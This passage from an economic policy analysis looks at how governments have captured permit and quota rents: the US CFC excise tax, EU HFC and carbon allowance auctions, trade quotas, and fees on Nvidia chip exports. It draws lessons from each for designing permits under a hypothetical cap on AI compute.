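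That would have made a later fee much easier to set. The FTC staff pointed out that to calculate the windfall from CFC prices, the EPA would need to know each company's production costs, which the company had an incentive to exaggerate. A compute regulator that had to give permits away at first could run this kind of auction and learn the permits' value in the first year.

### The 1989 excise tax

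Congress put a tax on the chemicals in its 1989 budget law, and the tax began on 1 January 1990, six months after the free allowances took effect. Companies paid a base rate per pound multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor, according to Boroshok's Internal Revenue Service article, *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. In 1990 the tax was $1.37 on a pound of CFC-12 and 82 cents on a pound of CFC-115. Congress had planned a base rate of $2.65 for 1993, but in 1992 it raised this to $3.35 and scheduled steep increases for later years.

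| Year | Base rate per pound | Base rate per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | $1.37 | $3.02 |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $3.68 |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $7.39 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $9.59 |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $11.79 |

The rate then rose by 45 cents a pound each year. The rate was much lower for some uses. Makers of rigid foam insulation, for example, paid about 25 cents a pound in 1993. Recycled chemicals were exempt.

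The tax also applied to imported products that contained the chemicals or were made with them. Otherwise a foreign computer maker that cleaned its circuit boards with untaxed CFC-113 would have had an advantage over an American one. The tax on imported products raised $80.1 million in 1993, about half of it from electronics. Anyone holding a large stock of the chemicals when the rate went up owed the difference, so there was little to gain from buying early.

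The tax raised $580.2 million in 1992 and $757.1 million in 1993. The money went into the government's general budget, with none set aside for people harmed by ozone loss or for other countries.

Comparing the tax per kilogram with the price increases the EPA expected is a better guide to the share of the windfall recovered than dividing these receipts by the agency's windfall estimate. The receipts are in later dollars and include chemicals that were not in the original rule, and the estimate assumed a slower phase-out. The EPA expected scarcity to add nothing to CFC prices in 1989 and between $2.21 and $5.48 a kilogram by 1994, in 1985 dollars. The 1990 tax was about $2.50 a kilogram in the same dollars, so it was already within the range the agency expected for 1994.

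Boroshok reports two views of the tax. One is that it captured a windfall producers would otherwise have kept. The other is that it raised prices so much that companies cut their use further than the treaty required. Both can be right at different times. In the compute example, if a government gives permits away and then taxes each hour at $2, a permit's value falls from $3 to $1 and the user still pays $5. If the tax is $4, an hour costs at least $6, so some users drop out, computing falls below the cap, and permits become worthless.

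By 1993 the CFC tax had probably reached that second stage. Companies paid $629 million that year on chemicals they made or imported in bulk. At $3.35 a pound, that is about 85 million kilograms, adjusted for ozone damage, or 28% of the base-year allowances for CFCs, while American law still allowed 75%. Including lightly taxed uses such as foam would raise the 28%, though probably not close to 75%. If the limit no longer restricted anyone, the allowances had lost their scarcity value and producers had no windfall left to tax. Some of the fall in use came from users changing their equipment because they knew a complete ban was coming.

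### The Multilateral Fund

In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs per person, but China and India were large enough to undo the treaty if they built up their own CFC industries. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members added the Multilateral Fund, to which richer countries contribute in proportion to their United Nations dues. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

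The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use another gas, the fund pays for the conversion, minus any savings that result. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the payments. In 1999 the committee also agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants. These payments resemble compensation for chip owners whose equipment stands idle, and they ended once the plants had closed.

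The fund got its money from governments' ordinary budgets, not from the scarcity rent. American producers, and later the US Treasury, received the rent from American allowances. In 1993 alone, the American tax raised about three times the fund's total budget for its first three years.

Malawi has few AI chips, so complying with a compute cap might require only a small inspection office and some staff training, at a cost of perhaps a few million dollars a year. An equal worldwide dividend of $22 a person would bring its 22 million people nearly $500 million. Paying for compliance is much cheaper than sharing the rent, and the Multilateral Fund shows that it can be enough to bring developing countries into a treaty. But it does not compensate countries for what the cap forbids their people to do, so it does not answer the argument from exclusion.

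### HFC quotas in Europe

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HFC-134a, the gas that replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, warms the climate about as much as 1.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce HFCs as well.

The European Union had already begun in 2015 to limit the amount of HFCs that companies could put on its market, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It gave most of the quota free to companies that had sold HFCs between 2009 and 2012, and kept 11% for newcomers. Prices hardly moved at first, partly because importers had built up stocks in 2014. In July 2017 the European Commission, which runs the system, reviewed the free quotas and saw no need to change them.

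Prices were already climbing by then. In January 2018 the limit fell by about a third, and some refrigerants sold for several times their earlier price. Quota holders could still buy the gas as cheaply as before on the world market and sell it in Europe at the scarcity price. High prices also encouraged smuggling, and hundreds of new companies, many with little previous interest in refrigerants, applied for quotas from the reserve.

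Regulation 2024/573 ended the free quotas. Since the 2025 allocation, companies have had to pay €3 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which comes to €4.29 for a kilogram of HFC-134a. The Commission argued that the quotas had become very valuable and that giving them away was splitting the market among more and more companies, at the expense of those that really depended on the trade. A charge discourages applicants who would want a quota only if it were free. Part of the money pays for running the system and the rest goes into the EU budget.

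The limit is about 43 million tonnes in both 2025 and 2026, so the charge can raise at most €129 million a year. The limit falls by about half in 2027, and revenue will fall with it if the rate stays the same. Because the charge is the same whether a quota is worth €4 or €30, holders keep most of the rent when gas is scarce. Price increases for HFC-134a in 2018 were probably well above €4.29 a kilogram, so a charge of this size would have recovered less than half of that year's windfall. The EU collected nothing during the ten years when quotas were free.

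A 2020 US law requires an 85% reduction in HFCs by 2036 through tradable allowances, as EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* explains. EPA gives producers and importers these allowances for free, mostly according to their past volumes. Congress attached no tax to the allowances, even though its 1989 tax on CFCs had been successful.

### Charging for compute permits after giving them away

If governments have to give AI companies free permits to get a cap started, they could still recover much of the rent later. In the compute example, a charge of $2 on each of the 60 billion permits would collect $120 billion a year and leave incumbents with $60 billion.

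Congress found it easier to tax the windfall than Iceland's Parliament did, mainly because it acted early. Few people had bought CFC allowances at a price that assumed they would stay untaxed. Each allowance lasted only a year, which was too short for banks and courts to treat it as property, as they did Iceland's quotas. The EPA's proposal had also described the allowances as privileges that the agency could change. European quota holders, too, had received their yearly allocations for free.

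CFC producers also had less reason to resist a tax than AI companies would. Du Pont had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it was already preparing to sell the replacements. A high tax on the old gases helped create a market for the new ones, which Congress left untaxed. AI companies have no replacement for compute, and they would be defending an income that could grow for as long as the cap lasted. If the original law included a charge, even one that started low and rose on fixed dates, governments would not have to impose one later against the companies' opposition.

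Congress taxed CFCs when companies sold or used them. If the United States alone taxed each hour of computing this way under a worldwide cap, and permits were valid everywhere, companies would move the work to chips in another country. The European charge is due when a company receives its quota, so the company can't avoid it by moving later. But a government can charge only for the permits it hands out. Unless the treaty provided for a common fund, the money would stay with the countries that received permits to distribute, just as the US government kept the revenue from the CFC tax.

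Governments would also have to raise the charge as permits became more valuable. If demand for AI grew until the marginal user would pay $8 an hour, a permit would be worth $6, and a fixed $2 charge would collect a third of the rent instead of two-thirds. Congress had to pass a new law in 1992 to raise its tax faster than planned. Auction revenue rises with the value of permits without new legislation, but incumbents must pay the full value of their permits from the start.

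## European carbon allowances: what changed when free permits gave way to auctions

Europe's carbon market began with free permits and later moved to auctions, partly for the same companies. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, limits the carbon dioxide that power stations and heavy industry may emit. A company must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. From 2005 to 2007, governments gave companies almost all of their allowances free. Since 2013, most power companies have had to buy theirs. Economists have studied the effects of the free allowances closely, and their findings help in judging two claims that AI companies might make: that free permits would keep compute cheap, and that companies would lose money without them.

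### Why a free allowance still raises the price

A power company that uses an allowance can no longer sell it. Suppose a gas-fired plant spends €40 on fuel for each megawatt-hour of electricity, an invented figure. Such a plant emits about 0.48 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, according to *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006). If allowances trade at €20 a tonne, the plant uses €9.60 worth of allowances per megawatt-hour.

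A customer offers €45. Before the carbon market existed, the owner would have accepted and earned €5. Now the owner can earn €9.60 by leaving the plant switched off and selling the allowances, so the owner rejects any offer below €49.60, whether the allowances were free or bought. Free allowances therefore increase the owner's profit without lowering the price of electricity.

In a wholesale power market, the most expensive plant that has to run in a given hour sets the price for every plant. If the gas plant sets the price, every producer gets €9.60 more. A coal plant needs more allowances than the gas plant, because it emits about 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and a nuclear plant needs none.

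| Plant | Cost of allowances per megawatt-hour | Change in profit if allowances are free | Change in profit if the owner must buy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas (sets the price) | €9.60 | +€9.60 | €0 |
| Coal | €17.00 | +€9.60 | −€7.40 |
| Nuclear | €0 | +€9.60 (it needs none) | +€9.60 (it needs none) |

Auctioning allowances removes the gain that gas and coal plants made from getting them free, but it doesn't remove the nuclear plant's gain. If a compute cap exempted small data centres, they would gain as the nuclear plant does, because they could charge $5 for an hour of computing that needed no permit.

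Pass-through, the share of the allowance cost that ends up in the selling price, can be lower than 100%. When electricity becomes more expensive, customers may use less of it, so the most expensive plant stays off and a cheaper one sets the price. Carbon costs can also make a coal plant more expensive to run than a gas plant that used to cost more, in which case the price rises by less than the coal plant's allowance cost. Companies may also hold prices down because they fear the government will step in.

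In the compute example, pass-through is 100% once the surplus chips have worn out, because a permit costs $3 and users pay $5 instead of $2. In the first years it is only two-thirds, because the permit costs $4.50 but users pay $3 more than before. Chip owners bear the remaining $1.50 through lower rental prices.

### How much of the cost reached electricity prices

Sijm and colleagues estimated pass-through in Germany and the Netherlands in two ways. First, they took the prices traders quoted during 2005 for electricity to be delivered in 2006, subtracted the cost of fuel, and measured how much the remainder rose with the cost of allowances. In Germany, the price rose by 117% of the allowance cost for peak hours and 60% for off-peak hours. In the Netherlands, the figures were 78% and 80%.

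A rate of 117% can't come from allowances alone. Gas became more expensive during 2005, which probably raised German peak prices, and the method attributed that increase to carbon. The estimates also depend heavily on the period. The rate for Dutch peak hours is only 38% when estimated from the first seven months of 2005.

The second method compared the price of electricity on the German exchange with the price in the same hour of 2004, after correcting for the cost of coal. In January 2005 the mid-afternoon price didn't yet reflect the whole allowance cost, but after that the electricity price and the allowance cost rose closely together. The pattern broke in September, when Germans were publicly debating whether companies should charge for allowances they had received free, and the companies became more cautious for a while.

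The evidence from Spain is stronger. Fabra and Reguant (2014), in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, had detailed data on power companies' bids in the Spanish wholesale market, so they could check whether companies treated free allowances as a cost when bidding, as well as whether prices rose. The price of allowances depends on demand across Europe, so a Spanish company could hardly have influenced it, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. They found that almost all of the cost reached electricity prices. *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from Fabra's university, UC3M, puts the companies' windfall at 80% of their emissions costs.

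Fabra and Reguant attribute the high rate to how electricity is sold. Companies bid very often, so changing a price costs them little, and customers barely reduce their use when the price rises. Compute differs on both points. AI companies often rent chips on long contracts and sell subscriptions at a fixed monthly price, so a permit cost might take a year or more to affect what users pay. But the delay would be the same whether permits were free or auctioned. The European evidence does not support the idea that free permits would hold prices down.

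Sijm and colleagues also used a model of the power market in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to estimate the total windfall. They assumed an allowance price of €20 and free allowances for 90% of the power companies' emissions. The free allowances were then worth between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion a year. The effect of higher electricity prices on profits ranged from a loss of €0.5 billion to a gain of €5.9 billion, depending on how strongly customers reacted and how much market power the companies had. The figure for the free allowances is more reliable because it is little more than the number of allowances multiplied by €20.

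Actual windfalls varied a lot from year to year. In spring 2006 official figures showed that companies as a whole had more allowances than they needed, and the price collapsed. By late 2007 a first-phase allowance was worth almost nothing, because companies could not carry it over into 2008.

### When the first owner of a permit doesn't matter

If companies can trade permits freely, the choice of who receives free ones changes who gets the money but not who does the computing. Suppose one AI company has a job worth $9 an hour and another has a job worth $4. A chip costs $2 an hour and a permit sells for $3. The second company would sell a free permit, because the sale earns $3 and running its job earns only $2. The first company would keep the permit and run its job. The $9 job runs either way, and whichever company receives the free permit is $3 richer.

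The American economists Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property in an article for VoxEU. It matters politically because legislators can use permits to win over opponents without making the cap looser or more costly to meet. In a fuller 2011 paper, they compared the theory with real cap-and-trade systems and found support for the property in some but not all.

One reason it can fail is that trading costs money. If checks and legal fees come to 50 cents a permit, a holder who values a permit at $2.80 won't sell to someone who values it at $3.20, although the buyer would make better use of it. These costs are small for carbon but could be larger for compute, because a regulator might want to inspect a buyer before letting it train a bigger model.

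Governments may also tie future free permits to present use. Suppose that a company gets half a free permit next year, worth $1.50, for every hour of compute it uses this year. The company with the $4 job now gets $3.50 by running it ($2 from the job and $1.50 from the half permit), which is more than the $3 it would get by selling its permit. It runs the job, and the company that would have bought the permit goes without. If everyone expects this kind of rule, companies will use compute on low-value jobs to protect their allocations. To avoid this, governments that give out free permits should base allocations on a year that ended before anyone knew about the cap, and never update them.

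The property also fails when a few companies are large enough to move the price. That is probably the most serious problem for compute.

### How Europe sells its allowances

European law made auctions the normal way to allocate carbon allowances in 2013. Power companies lost their free allowances, except for some in poorer member states that had to modernise their power stations. The change was a poor test of whether paying for allowances raises electricity prices, because an allowance cost only about €5 at the time.

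Most auctions take place on the European Energy Exchange (EEX) in Leipzig, several times a week. EEX's *Primary Auction Calendar* (2025) lists the bidding window as 9 to 11 a.m. Bidders submit a quantity and a price without seeing each other's bids. The exchange ranks the bids from the highest price down and accepts them until it has sold all the allowances on offer. All winners pay the price of the lowest accepted bid.

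Suppose a compute regulator offered 60 million permits this way. Company A bids $6 per permit for 30 million, B bids $4 for 20 million, C bids $3 for 15 million and D bids $2 for 20 million. A and B get all they asked for, which leaves 10 million for C and none for D. All three winners pay $3 per permit, so the regulator collects $180 million.

A small company can bid what a permit is worth to it, because its bid is unlikely to set the price. If each winner had to pay its own bid instead of a common price, companies would have to guess the lowest bid that would win, and those with the best market information would pay the least.

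The auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026). EU law doesn't provide for an equal dividend, which would have been about €96 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Member states received €23.9 billion directly, according to Silva's *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (2026). Another €6.5 billion went to the Modernisation Fund, which upgrades energy systems in poorer member states. The Social Climate Fund, which helps households with higher fuel costs, got €3.7 billion, and the Innovation Fund for new low-carbon technology got €2.6 billion. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, puts the total since 2013 at more than €245 billion.

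EU law divides 90% of the governments' own allowances among them according to their emissions in the years around 2005, and gives the other 10% to poorer members. Europe thus kept grandfathering for states after ending it for power companies. Germany, which was a large emitter, earned around €5.4 billion from these auctions in 2025, according to its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. That is more than a fifth of what all member states received directly. If a compute treaty divided the $180 billion rent by the same formula, with shares of existing compute in place of past emissions, the United States would receive about $117 billion, and $18 billion would be set aside for poorer countries. Auctions give the rent to governments instead of companies, but the governments still have to agree on how to split it.

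The income is also uncertain. Carbon prices fell by 29% over three months in early 2026, according to ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026). A similar fall in compute permit prices, if it lasted a year, would cut an equal worldwide dividend from $22 to about $16.

Companies that pay at auction can try to get the money back when governments spend it. In December 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted to make governments spend at least 75% of the revenue on cutting emissions in the sectors the market covers, compared with the 50% the Commission had proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). Much of this money would presumably go back to those sectors as subsidies. AI companies could ask for the same treatment, such as grants for more efficient chips.

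### Industry's free allowances and the border charge

Makers of steel, cement and similar goods kept most of their free allowances after 2013 because they compete with foreign factories that pay no carbon price. Governments worried that production would move abroad and emit just as much there, which economists call carbon leakage.

A free allowance with no conditions does little to prevent leakage. A steelmaker could close its European plant, sell the allowances and import steel. The EU therefore ties free allowances to output. It bases the number per tonne of product on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants, and it cuts a plant's allocation if production falls a lot. This keeps factories open but weakens the incentive to use less steel, since the price of steel no longer reflects the full carbon cost.

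In 2026 the EU began to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Bruegel describes the charge as a gradual replacement for free allowances. The law that created the charge cuts free allowances for these goods by 2.5% in 2026 and almost half by 2030, and ends them in 2034.

Industry has resisted this schedule. In July 2026 the Commission proposed letting companies keep free permits for longer (CNA, *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*, 2026). In November governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free allowances for 2026 to 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). At €70 each, close to the 2025 price, these would be worth about €8.5 billion. Bruegel points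 out that the border charge does not help European companies that sell abroad, and expects them to keep pressing for free allowances.

AI companies couldn't use the leakage argument against a truly worldwide cap, because they would have nowhere to move. If some countries with many chips stayed out, the argument would be stronger for compute than for steel. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of steel and look up how the factory made it, but they can't tell from a chatbot's answer how much computing went into the model. A border charge on compute would probably have to fall on the foreign company's sales, based on its own reports of how much compute it had used.

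### How many free permits would cover the companies' losses

In 2001, before the European market existed, the economists Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder found that giving American coal, oil and gas producers a small share of the permits for free would be enough to protect their profits and share value under a limit on carbon. Producers can pass most of the permit cost on to customers, so the permits are worth far more than the profits producers lose. If a permit costs $10 and customers bear $9 of that, producers lose about $1 for each permit they need, plus the profit on any lost sales.

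Power companies in Europe fit this pattern. Sijm and colleagues cite a study for the British government, which estimated that free allowances were raising the British power sector's profits by £800 million a year. The sector emitted 157 million tonnes and got free allowances for 134 million. It would have broken even with free allowances for 45 million tonnes, or 29% of its emissions, so two-thirds of the free allowances it got were pure gain.

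In the four-country model, the share is lower still. Under full competition, companies earn more than before even if they have to buy every allowance, so the industry as a whole is due no compensation. In the worst case, companies lose €542 million a year by having to buy allowances, about a tenth of what the free allowances were worth.

These totals don't show losses at individual companies. STEAG, a German company that burned only coal, would have lost money if it had been required to buy its allowances, while EDF, a French company that relied heavily on nuclear power, would have gained. Europe gave free allowances to both kinds of company, but it could have protected the losers for much less by compensating only them.

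The same test gives a much larger share in the first years of the compute example's use cap. Chip owners lose $150 billion a year and the permits are worth $270 billion, so giving owners about 56% of the permits for free would cover their loss. The share is high because owners bear a third of the permit price and 40% of their chips stand idle. It falls quickly if the surplus chips can do other work.

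| Situation | Chip owners' yearly loss | Yearly value of all permits | Share of permits that covers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First years, surplus chips stand idle | $150 billion | $270 billion | 56% |
| First years, cap covers only training and research, other customers pay $1.20 an hour | $80 billion | $228 billion | 35% |
| First years, same cap, other customers pay $2 an hour | $0 | $180 billion | 0% |
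| After the surplus chips wear out | $0 | $180 billion | 0% |

Compensation also takes a smaller share of permit revenue over a longer period. If the chips' ages were evenly spread, so that the surplus cleared in two years, owners would lose $150 billion in the first year and $120 billion in the second, a total of $270 billion. The permits bring in about $2 trillion over ten years, so compensating owners would take about 14% of the revenue.

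With chips as new as they are in 2026, the surplus would take about four years to clear, and owners would lose a little under $600 billion, or about 27% of ten years' permit income. Neither figure includes interest, and both assume that old chips would have kept earning $2 an hour without a cap. Faster new chips would probably have pushed that rate down, so the real loss is probably smaller. These calculations also leave out chipmakers, whose lost sales are a separate claim.

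Grandfathering could also give permits to the wrong companies, because the loss falls on the companies that own the chips, not the companies that used them. An AI company that rents chips from a cloud provider would pay much less for them under the cap and also receive free permits, while the cloud provider would get nothing for its idle machines. Governments could avoid this by compensating owners for the chips they held on a fixed date before the cap was announced, either in cash or in permits that expire after a few years.

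### Auctions with only a few bidders

Thousands of companies need European carbon allowances, and many others trade them. ESMA, the EU's financial market regulator, puts trading in 2025 at €777 billion, with banks and investment firms responsible for around 62% of the volume. A market for compute permits might have only a few big buyers, and Google might need a quarter of the permits.

A buyer of that size can lower the price by bidding for fewer permits. Suppose it would use 15 billion of the 60 billion permits at $3, the price if it bid honestly. It bids for only 13 billion, and gives up 2 billion hours that were each worth barely more than $5 to it. Users who value an hour at slightly less than $5 take them instead, and the permit price falls to $2.85. The company saves 15 cents on each of its 13 billion permits, almost $2 billion a year. Governments lose $9 billion, because the price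 falls for everyone.

Companies that collude can push the price much lower. In 1979 the American economist Robert Wilson showed that auctions with a single price for all winners can be vulnerable to this. Suppose the only three bidders agree to take 20 billion permits each. Each bids a very high price for almost all of its share and 10 cents for the last few permits. The lowest winning bid sets the price, so all three pay 10 cents per permit, and governments collect $6 billion instead of $180 billion. A company that broke the agreement could win only those last few permits cheaply. To get more, it would have to beat the others' high bids and pay that high price for all its permits.

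Companies may be able to divide an auction between them without talking to each other. In 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum, and each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, noticed that 18.18 million plus 10% is about 20 million, and read this as an offer to share. It bid 20 million on the cheaper five, and the auction ended with each company winning five blocks. Sealed bids prevent this kind of signal during an auction, but companies that bid against each other every week can still learn from past results.

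European companies can save allowances for later years, and at the end of 2025 they and other holders had a surplus of about 1.02 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. That is nearly a year's worth of emissions. When the surplus is large, the EU puts some allowances into a reserve instead of auctioning them. Saving carbon allowances does little harm, because a tonne warms the climate about as much in one year as in the next. But a company that saved compute permits for five years could then train one enormous model, which could defeat the purpose of the cap. Compute permits should therefore expire at the end of the year, or sooner.

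A company might also buy permits just to keep them from a rival. Leaving 6 billion permits unused would cost it at least $18 billion a year. If investors value the company at $1 trillion, that pays off as soon as they expect the rival's difficulties to raise its value by 2%. The unused permits wouldn't add to the danger the cap addresses, since less computing would take place. But users would pay more, and one company might end up with the only frontier model.

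Free permits don't remove these problems. Hahn showed in 1984 that a dominant company distorts the market whenever its initial allocation differs from what it would use under perfect competition. If it starts with too few permits, it buys too little to keep the price down, and if it starts with too many, it sells too little to keep the price up. This gives incumbents an argument for receiving permits roughly in line with their needs, because they would then have little reason to manipulate the price. The argument doesn't require the permits to be free, since a regulator could give each company an option to buy a fixed number at the average auction price.

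The simplest defence against low bids is a minimum price. With a floor of $2, the three colluding companies would pay $120 billion instead of $6 billion. If bids fell short, the regulator would hold back the unsold permits, so the cap could only become tighter. In European auctions, the exchange cancels the sale if the price comes out well below the current market price. That safeguard requires active trading outside the auction, which compute permits might not have in their first years.

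Purchase limits deal more directly with companies that want to shut out rivals. But a limit like Iceland's 12%, applied to owners of data centres, would stop Google from running chips it already has, including those it rents to thousands of customers. The limit would make more sense if it applied to whoever decides what the chips compute, and if it counted subsidiaries and close partners as one company.

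To discourage hoarding, the regulator could require companies to offer unused permits for sale some weeks before they expire, which would give rivals time to use them. Companies might run pointless jobs to avoid selling, so the regulator would need the same job records that inspectors use to check the cap.

More bidders, such as universities, smaller AI companies and traders, would also help. Traders would make collusion hard to sustain, because if the large companies agreed to bid 10 cents, a trader could bid 50 cents and resell the permits for close to $3. For this to work, security rules would have to let people with no chips hold permits for a short time.

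If governments had to start with free permits to get incumbents to agree, they could still hold a "zero revenue auction" like the one the EPA described for CFCs. Incumbents would keep the rent for as long as the free allocation lasted, but a new company could bid for every permit on the same terms.

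## Export quotas and chip licences: which government collects

Auctions raise money only for governments that have permits to sell, and under a worldwide cap some governments might have none. This problem is familiar from trade economics, where a limit on imports creates a rent that either the importing or the exporting country can collect.

### Three ways to cut the same imports

Suppose a country imports 2 million cars a year at $10,000 each and wants to cut this to 1.5 million. With fewer cars on sale, the price would rise to $12,000. The government could put a $2,000 tariff on each car and collect $3 billion a year. It could also auction 1.5 million import licences a year. An importer can buy a car abroad for $10,000 and sell it for $12,000, so each licence would fetch $2,000 and the government would again collect $3 billion.

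The government could instead ask the exporting country to ship only 1.5 million cars. The foreign carmakers would then charge $12,000 and keep the $3 billion, unless their own government made them pay for the right to export. Buyers pay the same price in all three cases, and the same 500,000 sales disappear. The rent goes to whoever issues the licences, or to the companies that get them free.

### Japan's limit on car exports

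In 1981 the United States chose the third option. Petrol prices had risen sharply after the Iranian revolution, Americans were buying small Japanese cars, and American carmakers were laying off workers. At President Reagan's request, Japan announced on 1 May that it would export no more than 1.68 million cars to the United States in the year from April 1981. Japan's trade ministry divided the limit among Japanese carmakers, mainly according to their past exports.

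The U.S. International Trade Commission later estimated that by 1984 the limit was adding about $1,300 to the price of a Japanese car and about $660 to the price of an American one, because Detroit faced less competition. The limit for that year was 1.85 million cars, so a tariff that added the same $1,300 to the price of each Japanese car would have brought the US Treasury about $2.4 billion. Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, evaluated the policy up to 1990 and counted this forgone tariff revenue alongside the effects on consumers and companies' profits.

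Only part of the higher price was rent. The limit was on the number of cars, not their value, so Japanese companies shipped larger and better-equipped models, which cost more to make. A compute cap based on the number of chips would similarly encourage companies to make each chip more powerful.

The American government had a reason to let Japan keep the rent. Under the trade rules of the time, a country that raised a tariff usually had to offer its trading partners something in return or accept retaliation. An export limit that Japan imposed on itself avoided both, and the rent made it easier for Japan to agree. Negotiators of a compute cap could likewise win over a reluctant country with extra permits, and no parliament would have to approve them as spending.

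Cars that Japanese companies built in America did not count towards the limit. According to City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past*, American Compass, a think tank that favours such policies, argues that the limit drew in foreign investment worth nearly three times its cost and created 26,600 assembly jobs. But Honda and Nissan had announced American factories before the limit began, so it can't have caused all of this.

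### Hong Kong's clothing quotas

From 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let rich countries limit the clothes they imported from poorer ones. The exporting governments usually handed out the quotas. Hong Kong gave them free to its traders, who could sell them to each other. The government neither encouraged nor prohibited these sales, and supply and demand set the prices, according to *Hong Kong's Textiles Quota Allocation System* (Hong Kong Legislative Council).

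These prices gave economists an unusual chance to see who got the rent. Krishna and Tan, in *Rent-sharing in the multi-fibre arrangement*, question the usual assumption that exporting countries received all of it. If they did, a shirt's price in Hong Kong plus the cost of the licence, transport and tariffs should equal its price in the United States. *Rent Sharing In the Multi‐Fibre Arrangement*, the published version, makes this comparison and corrects for differences in quality.

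Suppose a shirt costs $6 to make and $2 to ship and clear through customs, and the licence costs another $2, so the exporter's full cost is $10. If the shirt sells for $11 in the United States, the total rent is $3. The licence accounts for $2 of that, and the American buyer keeps the other $1. Krishna and Tan's evidence suggests that American buyers did take a share. One plausible explanation is that a few large American retailers bought from many small suppliers and could bargain down the price. The evidence is indirect, because a gap between two prices may also include unmeasured costs.

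Poor countries could lose part of a compute rent in the same way. If a treaty gave every country permits in proportion to its population, Malawi would have about 160 million a year. If it had to negotiate separately with three or four AI companies and sold its permits for $2 each instead of $3, it would lose $160 million that year. A single exchange where all countries sold their permits would make it much harder for the companies to underpay.

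### The 15% that Nvidia did not pay

The United States already rations foreign access to AI chips through export licences. It can require a licence even for chips made in Taiwan, because its rules cover foreign products that depend on American technology.

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made weak enough to comply with earlier export rules. It later allowed such sales after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue.

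Nvidia paid nothing under this arrangement. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that the administration had expected the money, but that Nvidia considered export fees illegal (Bardella, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap*). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law forbids fees for licence applications. In the 1980s, the EPA worried that it lacked the power to charge for CFC allowances. The legal obstacle is greater for chip exports, because Congress itself can't authorise an export tax.

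### The 25% tariff on chips bound for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the United States received 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that Trump first asked for 50%, that Huang suggested 15%, and that Trump then decided on 25%.

This time the US government collected the money as an import tariff. A chip made in Taiwan must pass an independent test in the United States before it can get a licence for China. When it enters the country for the test, the importer owes a 25% tariff under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026). Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, but the tariff order rules that out here. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so in practice the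 tariff applies to little except exports to China.

The senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, called this "an unconstitutional export tax system" in a November letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Huang described it to lawmakers as a regulation, saying, "It is not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement." Wyden and Neal's reading seems closer to what the tariff does, though a court might care more about where the importer pays it.

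Other critics object to the sales themselves. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger argued that Congress should not treat them as routine business, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. A fee on each chip makes this problem worse, because the government earns more when it approves more licences. A state that sold compute permits would also be tempted to issue more than its quota, because an extra billion permits would bring it $3 billion.

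A share of revenue is also a crude way to collect a scarcity rent. Suppose an H200 costs Nvidia $8,000 to supply and sells in China for $30,000. The tariff takes $7,500 and Nvidia keeps $14,500. If Nvidia had no other buyer for the chip, the licence made the whole $22,000 surplus possible, and the government got about a third of it. Much of that surplus, though, is Nvidia's usual profit rather than scarcity rent.

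But if an American customer would also have paid $30,000, permission to sell at that price in China is worth nothing to Nvidia. The company would have to charge a Chinese buyer $40,000 to keep $30,000 after the tariff, so the buyer would pay the whole tariff.

### How much the United States has collected

The Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 AI chips, including nearly 580,000 H200s, of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But in July an American official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

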